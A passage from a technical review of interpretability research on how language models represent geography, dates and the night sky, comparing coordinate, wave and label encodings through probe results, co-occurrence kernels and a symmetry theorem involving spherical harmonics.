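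This difference would be hard to see in a language model. Activations for place names also encode whether the place is a city or a lake, how famous it is and much else. All of this lowers the reverse score, whichever spatial code the model uses. Kutluozen and colleagues correct for this by dividing the score by a ceiling, the variance in as many leading components as there are coordinates. But the ceiling for the timeline is 0.45, so the wave code reaches 96% of it and again looks like a coordinate. One would first have to isolate the part of the activations that depends on position, for example by averaging over many names from the same small area. Modell's search for functions of position in Llama-2-7B comes closest to this, and he found many more than two.

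### Leaving out a country or a century

The codes also lead to different probe results for places unlike those in the fitting data. Suppose a map runs 10,000 km from south to north, and the model encodes latitude only as a sine that rises from one edge to the other. A researcher fits a linear probe to the middle half of the map. Its R² there is 0.999, yet it places a town at the northern edge 3,400 km from the centre instead of 5,000, because the sine flattens out beyond the fitted range and the probe cannot correct for this. A probe on stored coordinates would place the town correctly. Additional waves can move the flattening farther out, if they are strong enough for the probe to read.

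If a model has a separate label for each country, fitting a probe on data without French places gives no basis for putting weight on the direction for France. The probe therefore places French towns near the average of the fitting data, or near the average for Europe if the model also has a label for the continent.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving out one block of data at a time. The table shows the proximity error for Llama-2-70B, averaged over all blocks; chance is 0.5.

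| Dataset | Block | Error with the block in the fitting data | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For places, the error rises considerably but stays below chance, though only barely for the smallest model in New York, where it reached 0.473 with the borough left out. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions for countries they had left out, most lay in the right direction from the average of the fitting data but not at the right position. They called this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They added that this doesn't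 fully rule out regional labels, because a model could have a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

Europe accounts for nearly 30% of the world places in Barenholtz's version of the list. A probe that could identify only a place's continent might put a French town near the middle of Europe. Perhaps half of the European places would then have predictions closer to the town's true position than the town's own prediction. The error would be around 0.15, close to the measured 0.164. Comparing the probe with one that identifies only the continent would be more informative than comparing it with chance.

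The results for dates are harder to explain with labels. Leaving a century out of the probe's training data barely changed the error. If each century had its own unrelated direction, the probe's predictions for people who died in the missing century should have moved towards the overall average. The encoding of the sixteenth century must therefore be similar enough to those of the fifteenth and seventeenth for the probe to fill the gap. Coordinates and waves would both produce this similarity, and so would labels for overlapping eras.

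### Leaving out a continent or an age

Barenholtz left out much larger blocks. He divided the historical figures into five periods with roughly equal numbers of people, then predicted the dates in each period with a probe fitted to the other four. The table gives the median error in years for each period and the R² over the predictions for all five.

| Period left out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
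|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 328 | 337 |
| R², all periods | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With a random split, the probe on Llama-2 had an R² of 0.78 and a median error of 101 years. Barenholtz notes that the probe has to extrapolate only for the first and last periods, since the others have training data on both sides. The errors for Llama-2 are moderate in the middle periods and several times larger in the first and last.

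The last period is the most informative. A probe that dated everyone in it to 1814, the last year in the fitting data, would typically be wrong by about a century, but Llama-2's median error is more than three times that. Barenholtz reports only the size of the errors, not their direction, but the probe presumably dates many modern people to well before 1800. A wave that turns back could cause this, as could a probe that has no weights for modern vocabulary and falls back on an average of earlier eras.

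The results for continents are worse. Barenholtz left out Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania in turn, and R² was below zero for every encoding he tested.

| | R², latitude | R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | −0.03 | −0.68 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 |

Llama-2's median error for longitude in the Americas was 152.5°, enough to put New York at about the longitude of Delhi.

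The benchmark for these scores should be below zero, however. A predictor that ignored the names and always gave the average position in the fitting data would score below zero, because leaving out a continent moves the average away from it. With five equally large groups and all the variance between them, it would score 1 − 1/0.8² = −0.56. The continents differ in size, so this benchmark is only rough, but it suggests that Llama-2's probe recovers almost no information about the longitude of a continent left out of the fitting data, and probably a little about its latitude. The periods are nearly equal in size. If four fifths of the variance in dates lies between them, the benchmark is −0.45. Llama-2's 0.19 is well above that, and even GloVe's −0.11 then reflects some information about the order of the periods.

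Longitude is also a poor test of whether a model stores coordinates, because it isn't a linear function of position on a globe. A linear probe could fail to recover it even if the model stored every place as a point on a sphere. Latitude is close to a linear function of position along the Earth's axis, so the same explanation wouldn't account for a failure to recover latitude.

These failures count against the simplest coordinate view, in which one linear formula gives latitude everywhere. If the probe had found such a formula, the choice of continents in its training data would hardly matter. But regional associations predict the same failures, since the vocabulary that separates Norway from Italy is of little use for separating Canada from Mexico. A wave code also predicts them if the bend is strong enough. In the combined results, predictions are fairly good inside the fitted range and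 bad outside it. This pattern fits waves, overlapping regions and Gurnee and Tegmark's hierarchical mesh about equally well, but it doesn't fit an isolated label for each century or a probe that reads pure coordinates.

Coordinates could still be present alongside other information. A probe fitted to four continents uses whatever reduces its error on them, including regional features that correlate with latitude there. On the fifth continent those features cause errors, even if the activations also contain a good direction for north. Barenholtz's results make this plausible, because Llama-2's activations ordered places within countries much better after he removed everything predictable from the country.

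He fitted that within-country probe to places from all continents, so it doesn't show whether north has the same direction in each of them. One could instead fit it without the Americas and check whether it orders the towns of Mexico or Canada from south to north. That would be a fairer test of a shared direction than using a probe to locate a whole continent left out of the fitting data.

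## Whether text about places and dates really depends only on distance

The wave account assumes that the co-occurrence of two places or dates depends only on the distance between them. It requires that co-occurrence fall with distance on average, and that pairs equally far apart co-occur equally strongly, whether they lie in Kansas or in Bavaria. A curve of averages can confirm only the first requirement. Testing the second means measuring how far individual pairs deviate from the curve.

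### Months and years in Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested both parts for months and years. They computed M for the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia, using 3.37 million articles with 2.72 billion words. For each interval between two months, they plotted the mean and standard deviation of M. The exponential kernel they fitted wraps around the year, so its value for April and January adds up contributions from the January before that April, the January after it, and the Januaries of more distant years.

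They call the agreement excellent except at an interval of zero, that is, in how often a month's name recurs near itself. They argue that this mismatch is harmless because it adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and so leaves the waves in the same order. But it does change their relative strengths. In the example of the four lake towns, the circle had an eigenvalue of 0.8 and the alternating wave 0.2, so their amplitudes differed by a factor of 2. Adding 0.2 to both eigenvalues would reduce that factor to 1.6.

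M is negative for some pairs of years, which means those years appear together less often than by chance. An exponential can't be negative, so Karkada and colleagues added a constant to all the values before fitting. Centring the embeddings removes any such constant, so this step doesn't affect the predicted shapes. After the shift, an exponential in the number of years separating a pair again fits well. The researchers also checked calendar dates, treating each one, such as "January 1", as a single word. The embeddings of the 365 dates traced the predicted curves.

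The symmetry fails for some years. The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of articles about the wars. Writers presumably mention 1914 and 1918 together far more often than 1884 and 1888, although both pairs are four years apart.

Ambiguous names also break the symmetry. Karkada and colleagues converted the corpus to lower case, so the month of May and the verb "may" became the same word. Suppose four fifths of its occurrences are the verb, which appears near "April" as often as chance predicts, while the month appears near "April" three times as often as chance predicts. The combined word then appears near "April" 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 times as often as chance predicts, and M falls from 1 to 0.33. Karkada and colleagues therefore left May out when they computed the principal components. Place names have the same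 problem, since "Georgia" is a state and a country, and "Washington" is a state, a city and a president.

The way years are spelled can also add structure to a language model's representations. Gemma 2 2B splits years into digits, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another because the years end in the same digits. This similarity still depends on the gap between the years, so it roughly respects translation symmetry, but it rises again at gaps of 100 years for reasons unrelated to how people write about history.

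### The 48 states

The evidence for places is weaker. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed M = 10 exp(−d/20), where d is the distance in degrees, instead of fitting a kernel to the counts. They chose the 10 and the 20 by eye. The formula gives values as high as 10, but M can't exceed 2, so it isn't a literal description of co-occurrence. The factor of 10 only rescales the eigenvectors' strengths, and they report that the patterns barely depend on either number.

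The predicted patterns resemble not only those in word embeddings and Gemma 2 2B but also those in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma. The match is loose in several respects, however:

- The strongest component in Gemma 2 2B separates states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Karkada and colleagues omitted it.
- The prompt for both Gemma models was "The location of the US state", followed by the name, which may bring out geographic information.
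- Each map has its own colour scale, so the maps show the shapes of the patterns but not their relative strengths.
- The full tables of inner products between states contain other signals besides distance, though Karkada and colleagues judge that geography dominates.

Like the horseshoe that years form, these slowly varying patterns are weak evidence for translation symmetry, because they would also appear if the similarity between places fell off faster with distance in New England than in the West. A model that represented only a few regions and which of them border each other would produce stepped versions of the same maps.

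Earlier research on place names supports the first part of the assumption. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared cities by the words that co-occur with their names in Wikipedia and found that similarity correlated strongly with geographic distance. But it calculated this correlation after sorting the pairs of cities into 1,000 bins by similarity and averaging the distances within each bin. The averaging removes the scatter between pairs, which a test of the symmetry would need.

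The review *Geo-Text Data and Data-Driven Geospatial Semantics* (2018) describes two studies of news articles. In a 2014 study, the relatedness of places fell with distance, but more slowly than human movement between places does. In a 2017 study, the effect of distance varied by topic, so two regions will have different kernels if news about one is mostly about trade and news about the other is mostly about sport.

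For obscure places, the counts are too small to test whether co-occurrence depends only on distance. Suppose two villages are each named 300 times in a corpus the size of the Wikipedia corpus used by Karkada and colleagues. By chance, the names would appear within sixteen words of each other about 0.001 times. Even if they truly co-occurred a hundred times more often than chance, the expected count would be only 0.1. The observed count would therefore usually be zero, which gives M its minimum of −2, and a single joint mention would raise M almost to its maximum of 2.

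A place's fame seems to matter in language models too. Barenholtz's probes on Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.89 for latitude and 0.90 for longitude on test places that have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector, but only 0.70 and 0.71 on the 695 that don't. The places without a vector are probably more obscure on average. If so, the model locates well-documented places more accurately, although an ideal kernel would treat all places alike.

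### A circle of months without month-to-month counts

If a map or circle depended on how often a few names occur together, small irregularities in those counts could ruin it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only as often as chance predicts. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the whole vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months other than May still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original values of M.

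The paper's abstract describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but it edits the table of co-occurrence counts, not the text. A sentence that mentions April, June and "spring" no longer links the two months directly, but it still counts towards the association between April and "spring".

Seasonal words such as "spring" can explain the result. In a second experiment, Karkada and colleagues used a table of only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with the entries between months set to zero. The months still came out in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer came out in order.

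The seasonal words were selected by how strongly their association with the months rises and falls over the year, which uses the known order of the months. This selection made the reconstruction more efficient but wasn't necessary for it, because words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error as their number grew, only more slowly.

### Why a few deleted entries hardly matter

In a simple case of the hidden-variable model, the entry of M for two seasonal words is c cos θ, where θ is the angle between their times on the circle of the year. The vocabulary consists of the 12 months and H other seasonal words, with each group spread evenly over the year. The waves that complete one cycle per year have the eigenvalue c(12 + H)/2, which grows with the number of seasonal words, and all other eigenvalues are zero.

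Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months subtracts a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 6c, regardless of the number of other words, H. The Davis-Kahan theorem limits the rotation of eigenvectors to roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between eigenvalues. Here that ratio is 12/(12 + H), which is about 0.1 for a hundred other words and 0.01 for a thousand.

In this simple case, one can also solve for the new eigenvectors exactly. The leading eigenvalue becomes c(H/4 + √(H²/16 + 3H)), and the months lie on a smaller but still perfect circle in the leading two dimensions.

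| Other seasonal words | Radius of the months' circle compared with before the deletion |
|---|---|
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The deletion shows up in a second pair of eigenvectors. For a hundred other words, this pair has eigenvalue −5.4c, compared with 55.4c for the leading pair. Keeping both pairs with their signs would make their contributions to the inner products between months cancel, which would restore the zeros. An embedding with few dimensions drops the weak pair and keeps the circle. This is why Karkada and colleagues stress moderate dimensions and expect low-dimensional embeddings to resist noise better. In their data, the error fell in proportion to 1/√H, more slowly than in this calculation, probably because real words carry much information besides their season.

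### The missing experiment on places

Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion experiment only on months. A geographic version would assign each word a location, with "bayou" near Louisiana and "lobster" near Maine, then set M to zero for every pair of states and check whether the embeddings still arrange the states as a map. The controlled experiment in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* suggests that they might not, because maps appeared there only if the place names themselves occurred together.

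The hidden-variable model makes an assumption about each word separately, and there is some evidence on this assumption for place names. *Geospatial analysis of toponyms in geotagged social media posts* (2024) measured where people use place names on Twitter. Each name has a core area where its use is most likely, and outside the core the probability falls slowly, as a power of the distance. The model requires a peak of this kind, but it also requires the peak to have the same shape for every word, and the core for "Texas" must be far larger than the core for "Waco". If the peaks differ in width, how often two names co-occur depends on which names they are as well as on the distance between the places.

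The Twitter study, like the hidden-variable model, treated words as independent once the position is fixed, but it noted that the presence of one place name might make another more or less likely to appear.

The closest geographic counterparts to the seasonal words are the ordinary words that Barenholtz found to track latitude or longitude, but some of them don't behave as the model requires. The spelling "centred" should be about as common in text about Australia as in text about Scotland, because the choice between "centred" and "centered" follows national convention. The use of such a word doesn't decline gradually with distance from a single place. Deleting the direct counts between places might therefore leave enough information to sort the places by country, but not enough to draw a map.

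### Recent years are farther apart

Language models and text embeddings provide evidence of another departure from symmetry, in which a decade in the distant past covers less distance in the representation than a recent one. Modell and colleagues examined activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, released in 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation related to the year, and measured distances along the resulting curve. The years were almost perfectly in order, but more recent years were farther apart than earlier ones.

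Replacing each year with log(2019 − year) made distances along the curve nearly proportional to distances on the new scale, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the nine years from 1990 to 1999 span almost five times the distance of the nine years from 1900 to 1909. By contrast, the days of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model were nearly evenly spaced around a circle, with a correlation of 0.97.

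In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a similar compression in larger models. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million pairs per model. For most models, a distance computed from the logarithm of each year's separation from 2025 best predicted the ratings. By this measure, 1525 and 1625 are log(500/400) = 0.22 apart, while 1915 and 2015 are log(110/10) = 2.40 apart. When the prompt called the same values numbers instead of years, the logarithm of the number itself best predicted most models' ratings.

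Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 in this analysis rather than estimating it. As a separate check, they looked for the period in which the models rated neighbouring years as least similar. In the five models with a fairly clear result, this period fell between 2010 and 2024. They also found that, in three text-embedding models, years in the distant past and the future formed dense clusters. They suggest that future years have similar associations because text about them is especially sparse.

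These results rule out exact symmetry under shifts of the calendar, but they are compatible with a different symmetry. If similarity depends only on the difference between log(2019 − x) and log(2019 − y), multiplying both 2019 − x and 2019 − y by the same constant does not change it. The steps from 1999 to 1979 and from 1979 to 1939 then count as equally long, because each doubles the number of years before 2019. The mathematics of waves still applies, but the waves are regular on the logarithmic scale and get longer in calendar years towards the past.

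It isn't clear how this fits with the Wikipedia counts, where Karkada and colleagues found that M for two years depends mainly on the number of calendar years between them. The difference could come from GPT-2's training on web pages, which probably concentrate more on recent years than an encyclopaedia does, or it could arise inside the model. Measuring the kernel in a model's own training text would distinguish between these explanations.

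Durations also follow a logarithmic scale. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) descriptions of situations with time spans from one day to 500 years. Along the direction that separates short spans from long ones, the average activation was almost linear in the logarithm of the span, with R², averaged over layers, ranging from 0.905 to 0.954. This result is about how long something lasts, not when it happens, so it isn't evidence about the kernel for dates.

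### Six towns in two countries

National borders are potentially the most serious problem for the symmetry of space, since places on the same side of a border share a government and often a language. For example, six towns, A to F, might be evenly spaced in a row, with A, B and C in one country and D, E and F in its neighbour. C is then as close to D as it is to B, but it shares a country only with B.

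M is 1 for a town and itself under both kernels. Under the distance kernel, it halves with every step along the row. Under the country kernel, it is 0.5 for two different towns in the same country and 0.1 for towns in different countries. The table gives the leading coordinates of the centred embeddings.

| Town | Distance kernel, first coordinate | Distance kernel, second coordinate | Country kernel, first coordinate |
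|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.59 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| B | −0.56 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| C | −0.23 | 0.49 | −0.53 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| F | 0.59 | −0.46 | 0.53 |

The distance kernel places the towns in order along an arch. The border has no effect on the kernel, so C is 1.00 from both B and D.

The country kernel produces two clusters, one for each country, separated along the first dimension. The other four dimensions all have the same eigenvalue, and in them the three towns of each country form an equilateral triangle. Every town is 1.00 from the other towns in its own country and 1.34 from every foreign town, so the border town C is no closer to D than to F. The embedding does not encode the order of the towns within a country. Yet a linear probe on the first coordinate alone predicts position along the row with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the first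 coordinate of the distance kernel.

At continental scale, with countries in place of towns, the data look more like the distance kernel. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe usually placed a country left out of its training data in the right direction, which it could not have done if every country were equally far from every other. Labels for continents may explain part of this success.

Within countries, the answer differs between static word vectors and Llama-2-7B. Averages of static word vectors resemble the country kernel, since Barenholtz's probes on them found almost no geographic order within countries. Llama-2-7B lies between the two patterns, because its activations order places within countries moderately well after he removes what the country predicts. Karkada and colleagues' word embeddings seem to contradict the result for static vectors, since they arrange the US states by position within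 a single country. But the states are well documented and their names are frequent. The components were also computed from the states alone, whereas a probe fitted to the whole world mostly uses differences between countries.

The state-shaped features that Modell found in Llama-2-7B are not decisive evidence that internal borders matter too, because he rotated 32 functions of position to make each one close to zero over most of the map. Rotating smooth waves in this way would also produce local bumps, since waves of different lengths can add up to a peak in one place and cancel elsewhere. The bumps would have to follow state lines, not just be the size of states, to show an effect of borders.

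Real text probably combines the two kernels. In the example, halving the distance kernel for pairs on opposite sides of the border increases the distance between C and D from 1.00 to 1.22 and leaves distances within each country unchanged. C is then closer to B than to D, but still closer to D than to F. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Barenholtz compared pairs of places within a country to equally distant pairs across a border. That comparison would show how much a border reduces the kernel in real text.

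## Flat map or sphere: rotations of the globe and the night sky

Suva, the capital of Fiji, lies at 178° east, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, at 172° west. They are about 1,150 km apart, but their longitudes differ by 350° because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° between them. A model that stored longitude along a straight line would place them at opposite ends of its map.

Three other coordinates have no such break. On a globe of radius 1, the place at latitude φ and longitude λ has the position

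x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ.

Neighbouring places always have similar values of x, y and z, and every rotation of the globe multiplies (x, y, z) by a 3-by-3 matrix. For example, the quarter turn that sends (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y) moves the points on the equator at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° east to latitudes 0°, 45°, 90° and 45° north. An affine map of latitude and longitude turns equal steps into equal steps, so if it moved the first three points correctly, it would send the last to 135° north, which doesn't exist. A model therefore has a fixed affine map for every rotation of the globe if it stores x, y and z, but not if it stores latitude and longitude.

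A flat map and a sphere hardly differ over a small region. In a circular region 40° across, about the width of the contiguous United States, the bulge accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in x, y and z. The work of Karkada and colleagues on the 48 states, which used a flat distance formula, therefore can't show whether a model's representation of the whole globe is flat or spherical. Controlled training hasn't shown this either. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), a study of small models trained on city coordinates, deliberately used a flat map, on the grounds that a model has to construct its own encoding whatever the shape of the world.

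### Probes for a globe

In 2024 jacob_drori fitted a probe for the x, y and z coordinates of places on Gurnee and Tegmark's list, using activations from 70% of the way through Llama-3-8B-Instruct. jacob_drori left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country. On places held out of the fitting, the predicted position was on average 535 miles (860 km) from the true one, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

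This is accurate enough to rule out an encoding that represents position only as latitude and longitude. If places covered the globe evenly, a linear formula using only latitude and longitude could recover z with an R² of 0.99, because the sine of latitude is nearly linear over most latitudes, and y with an R² of 0.56. It could not recover x at all, because x peaks at the Greenwich meridian and falls off equally to the east and west. The typical error in x alone would be about 3,700 km.

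Country labels would pass the test, however, just as they do when the probe's target is latitude and longitude.

A model with a perfect globe could score well on Gurnee and Tegmark's longitude probe, so a good score doesn't show that the map is flat either. If places covered the globe evenly, a linear formula in x, y and z would reach an R² of only 0.56 for longitude. But real places cluster in the Americas, in Europe and Africa, and in Asia. Seen from above the North Pole, these three clusters form a triangle, and a linear formula can assign any three values to the corners of a triangle.

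Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, kept latitude and longitude as the probe's output but changed how they counted its errors. They worked with two fairly small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and cities from 100 countries. In place of the squared error in degrees they used the great-circle distance, the length of the shortest route over the Earth's surface:

d = 2r arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2)).

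Here r is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the predicted and true latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the errors in latitude and longitude. A longitude error of 360° adds no distance, and one of 10° adds less distance in Norway than in Kenya.

With squared error, the map from GPT-Neo showed countries as shapeless blobs and mixed China and Japan together. The great-circle loss separated the countries and moved them to roughly their true positions. The researchers also used the probes to edit activations towards a city's true location. In DeBERTa, edits based on the great-circle loss raised the accuracy of a country classifier by 0.025 more than edits based on squared error, while in GPT-Neo the two helped about equally. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the geometry of the Earth as well as the numbers for latitude and longitude.

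That conclusion is too strong, because the loss function is part of the probe, not the model. A linear probe couldn't track longitude all the way around a closed ring of activations with any loss, since a linear function rises along one half of the ring and falls along the other. The map may be better only because the new loss weights errors more sensibly. The prompt also asked for "the latitude and longitude of" each city, and the activations were averaged over all the prompt's tokens, including the name of the city's province or state.

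A fairer comparison would fit several shapes to the same activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, did this for cities around the world in three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a shape and compute the distance between every two cities on it.
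2. Find points in a low-dimensional space whose straight-line distances match these as closely as possible.
3. Fit a linear formula from the activations to those points, and check the distances it predicts for held-out cities.

For a sphere with distances measured straight through it, the second step returns x, y and z, so the method becomes the globe probe. The score, called stress, is the squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared distances. The sphere with straight-line distances had the lowest stress in all three models, between 0.10 and 0.12. Great-circle distances gave 0.12 to 0.14, and the flat map and the cylinder gave 0.13 to 0.17.

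The great-circle version is at a disadvantage because no set of points in ordinary space can match its distances exactly. Every place on the equator is halfway between the poles, but a straight line between two points has only one midpoint. The sphere's lead over the flat map and the cylinder is more informative, because an encoding with a separate label for each country should fit all three about equally well. The lead is therefore modest evidence that the activations themselves curve like a globe, though Tiblias and colleagues warn that scores for different shapes are often close, as they are here.

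Feuerstein and colleagues asked only whether longitude forms a loop. They took much-viewed cities from Gurnee and Tegmark's list, embedded their names with a Google model, and divided the world into three stretches, each with its own axis. The cities' order along each axis correlated with their true order, at 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan.

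On a straight longitude axis, Los Angeles is farther from Tokyo than New York is, so the American cities on the third stretch should have come out in reverse. The result counts against such an axis, but it doesn't require a loop. The same order would appear if text about Californian cities had more in common with text about Japan than text about Manhattan does. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest only that the model may capture a circle.

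### 188 objects in the night sky

The Earth is an awkward sphere to test because sea covers most of it and countries divide up the land. Stars are spread more evenly across the sky, which astronomers describe as the inside of a sphere around the Earth. On this sphere, declination corresponds to latitude and right ascension to longitude, including the break where 360° meets 0°.

In July 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters (*Sky sphere representation in language models*). They chose 188 objects: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near the object, such as "in star atlases X lies close to", and recorded the activation at the last token. None of the sentences mentioned coordinates.

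The researchers reduced the activations at each layer to their top principal components, fitted a linear formula for x, y and z to all objects but one, and used it to predict the position of the one left out. With the top eight components, six of the seven models gave clear results. Their best R² values ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, and their lowest median errors from 12° to 21°. Random guessing would give a median error of 90°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so the better predictions usually land in the right constellation or next to it.

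Leaving out one object is a mild test, since leaving out Betelgeuse, for instance, keeps Rigel and the constellation Orion in the fitting data. The result is convincing because it uses so few components. Eight components are too few to give each of 88 constellations a separate direction, and a formula with 27 adjustable numbers has too few to encode 188 positions individually. The constellations must therefore already lie in roughly the right arrangement in the activations. In the deeper layers of many models, the first component separates stars from constellations, and the next three contain the sphere.

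A flat chart of right ascension and declination could produce some of the same correlations as a sphere, so Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested the two against each other. They wrote the squared distance between the average activations of each pair of objects as a weighted sum of the squared differences in x, y, z, right ascension and declination. Squared distances work here because they add up when an encoding consists of several perpendicular parts.

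Declination and its sine are almost the same quantity, so the weights can't separate them, and the researchers set both aside. The sphere's other two coordinates received clearly positive weights, while right ascension received a weight of zero or less. So within the top eight components, the models don't represent the sky as a flat map with a cut in it.

The test can't exclude a cylinder, which wraps around in right ascension but doesn't narrow towards the poles. For objects spread evenly over the sky, the cylinder's coordinate sin(RA) has a correlation of 0.96 with the sphere's cos(Dec) sin(RA), so either shape would give nearly the same weights. Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked for a three-dimensional map of space but found no consistent relation between a star's distance from the Earth and its distance from the centre of the sphere in activation space, though constellations tended to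 lie farther out than stars.

They say the sky sphere is, to their knowledge, the first curved encoding of more than one dimension that doesn't break down into one-dimensional parts. Tiblias and colleagues obtained a spherical fit for cities earlier, but the evidence for the sky sphere is much stronger.

### A sphere that depends on the question

The sphere nearly disappeared when Berdnikov and Liokumovich switched to 25 generic sentences, such as "in mythology, X represents" and "the temperature of X is". R² was close to zero in the top eight components. In the top 32, it was low and fell further in later layers.

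Gurnee and Tegmark, by contrast, found that the prompt hardly affected their probes. The most likely reason is that the two teams read the activations at different points in the text. Gurnee and Tegmark read them at the end of the name, where the model may retrieve a location in case it helps predict later text. Berdnikov and Liokumovich read them at the end of the sentence, where the model is about to predict the next word, and a star's position helps little in predicting its temperature.

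This suggests that the sky sphere may be less a map than an arrangement of likely answers, which the model builds when it has to name a neighbour. After "the closest constellation to X is", the answers are nearly the same for two neighbouring stars and different for two distant ones. Activations that served only to produce these answers would therefore be similar for neighbours and dissimilar for distant objects. Du, He and Su proved that final activations have a symmetry of this kind when the probabilities of the answers have it.

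Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with a more varied set of sentences and kept the types that worked best, those about close neighbours in the night sky, so their scores come from favourable conditions. Even so, the sphere was hard to find in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although that model can state the coordinates of most of the stars to within a degree.

### What "irreducible" means and why it matters

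Berdnikov and Liokumovich left open whether the statistics of text could explain the sphere. Storan and colleagues took up the question in October 2026 with a theorem that extends the argument about waves from shifts to other groups of transformations.

The theorem depends on breaking linear representations into their smallest parts. In the example of the four towns round a lake, moving every town one place turned the first two coordinates by 90° and changed the sign of the third. The plane and the vertical line never mix, so this three-dimensional representation splits into a two-dimensional and a one-dimensional part. A linear representation is irreducible if it can't split any further, which means that no line, plane or other smaller space through the origin stays in place under all of its matrices. (Storan and colleagues use complex numbers, with which the lake's plane splits once more.)

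If a globe turns only about its polar axis, the axis and the plane of the equator both stay in place, so the representation on (x, y, z) is reducible. If the globe can turn in any direction, rotations can carry any line through its center onto any other, and likewise any plane. No line or plane then stays in place under every rotation, so the representation is irreducible.

Storan and colleagues prove that if every transformation in a group leaves the co-occurrence measure M unchanged, the coordinates of the embeddings are entries of the matrices of the group's irreducible representations. As with waves on a ring, the kernel determines only how strong each pattern is. In the basic version of the theorem, exactly one transformation carries any given word to any other, as with the months.

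Storan and colleagues tried this on music, where the order of transformations matters. Transposing or inverting all 24 major and minor chords leaves their co-occurrence in 371 chorales by Bach roughly unchanged. The positions that the theorem predicts for the chords matched the leading plane of their embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98.

### From rotations to spherical harmonics

The theorem has to be extended for stars, because many rotations carry Sirius to Vega. Any one of them can be followed by a turn about Vega's position, which gives another. The irreducible parts that remain consist of spherical harmonics. There are three of degree 1, x, y and z, and five of degree 2, which can be taken as xy, yz, xz, x² − y² and 3z² − 1, up to constant factors. In general, there are 2ℓ + 1 of degree ℓ. A rotation turns each harmonic into a combination of harmonics of the same degree.

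The symmetry makes these the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table, much as it does for waves on a ring. If the kernel depends only on the angle between two objects, rotating a pattern and multiplying it by the table gives the same result in either order. Every rotated copy of an eigenvector is therefore an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The rotated copies of xy include combinations of all five harmonics of degree 2, so all five must share one eigenvalue. Patterns of different degrees can't mix, because rotations transform them in different ways.

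For a kernel C(t), where t is the cosine of the angle between two objects, the eigenvalue for degree ℓ is

c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt,

with the integral running from −1 to 1. P_ℓ is a Legendre polynomial, and the first two after the constant are P₁ = t and P₂ = (3t² − 1)/2. The formula assumes that the objects cover the sphere densely and evenly.

Take the kernel C(t) = eᵗ. It is 2.72 for an object and itself, 1 for objects 90° apart and 0.37 for objects on opposite sides of the sky. (As with the kernel for the US states, the overall scale doesn't matter.) Then

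- c₁ = ½ ∫ t eᵗ dt = 1/e = 0.368
- c₂ = ½ ∫ ½(3t² − 1) eᵗ dt = ½(e − 7/e) = 0.072.

Multiplying each weight by the number of harmonics gives the variance that a whole degree contributes.

| Degree | Harmonics | Weight of each | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.368 | 72% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.072 | 23% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.010 | 5% |

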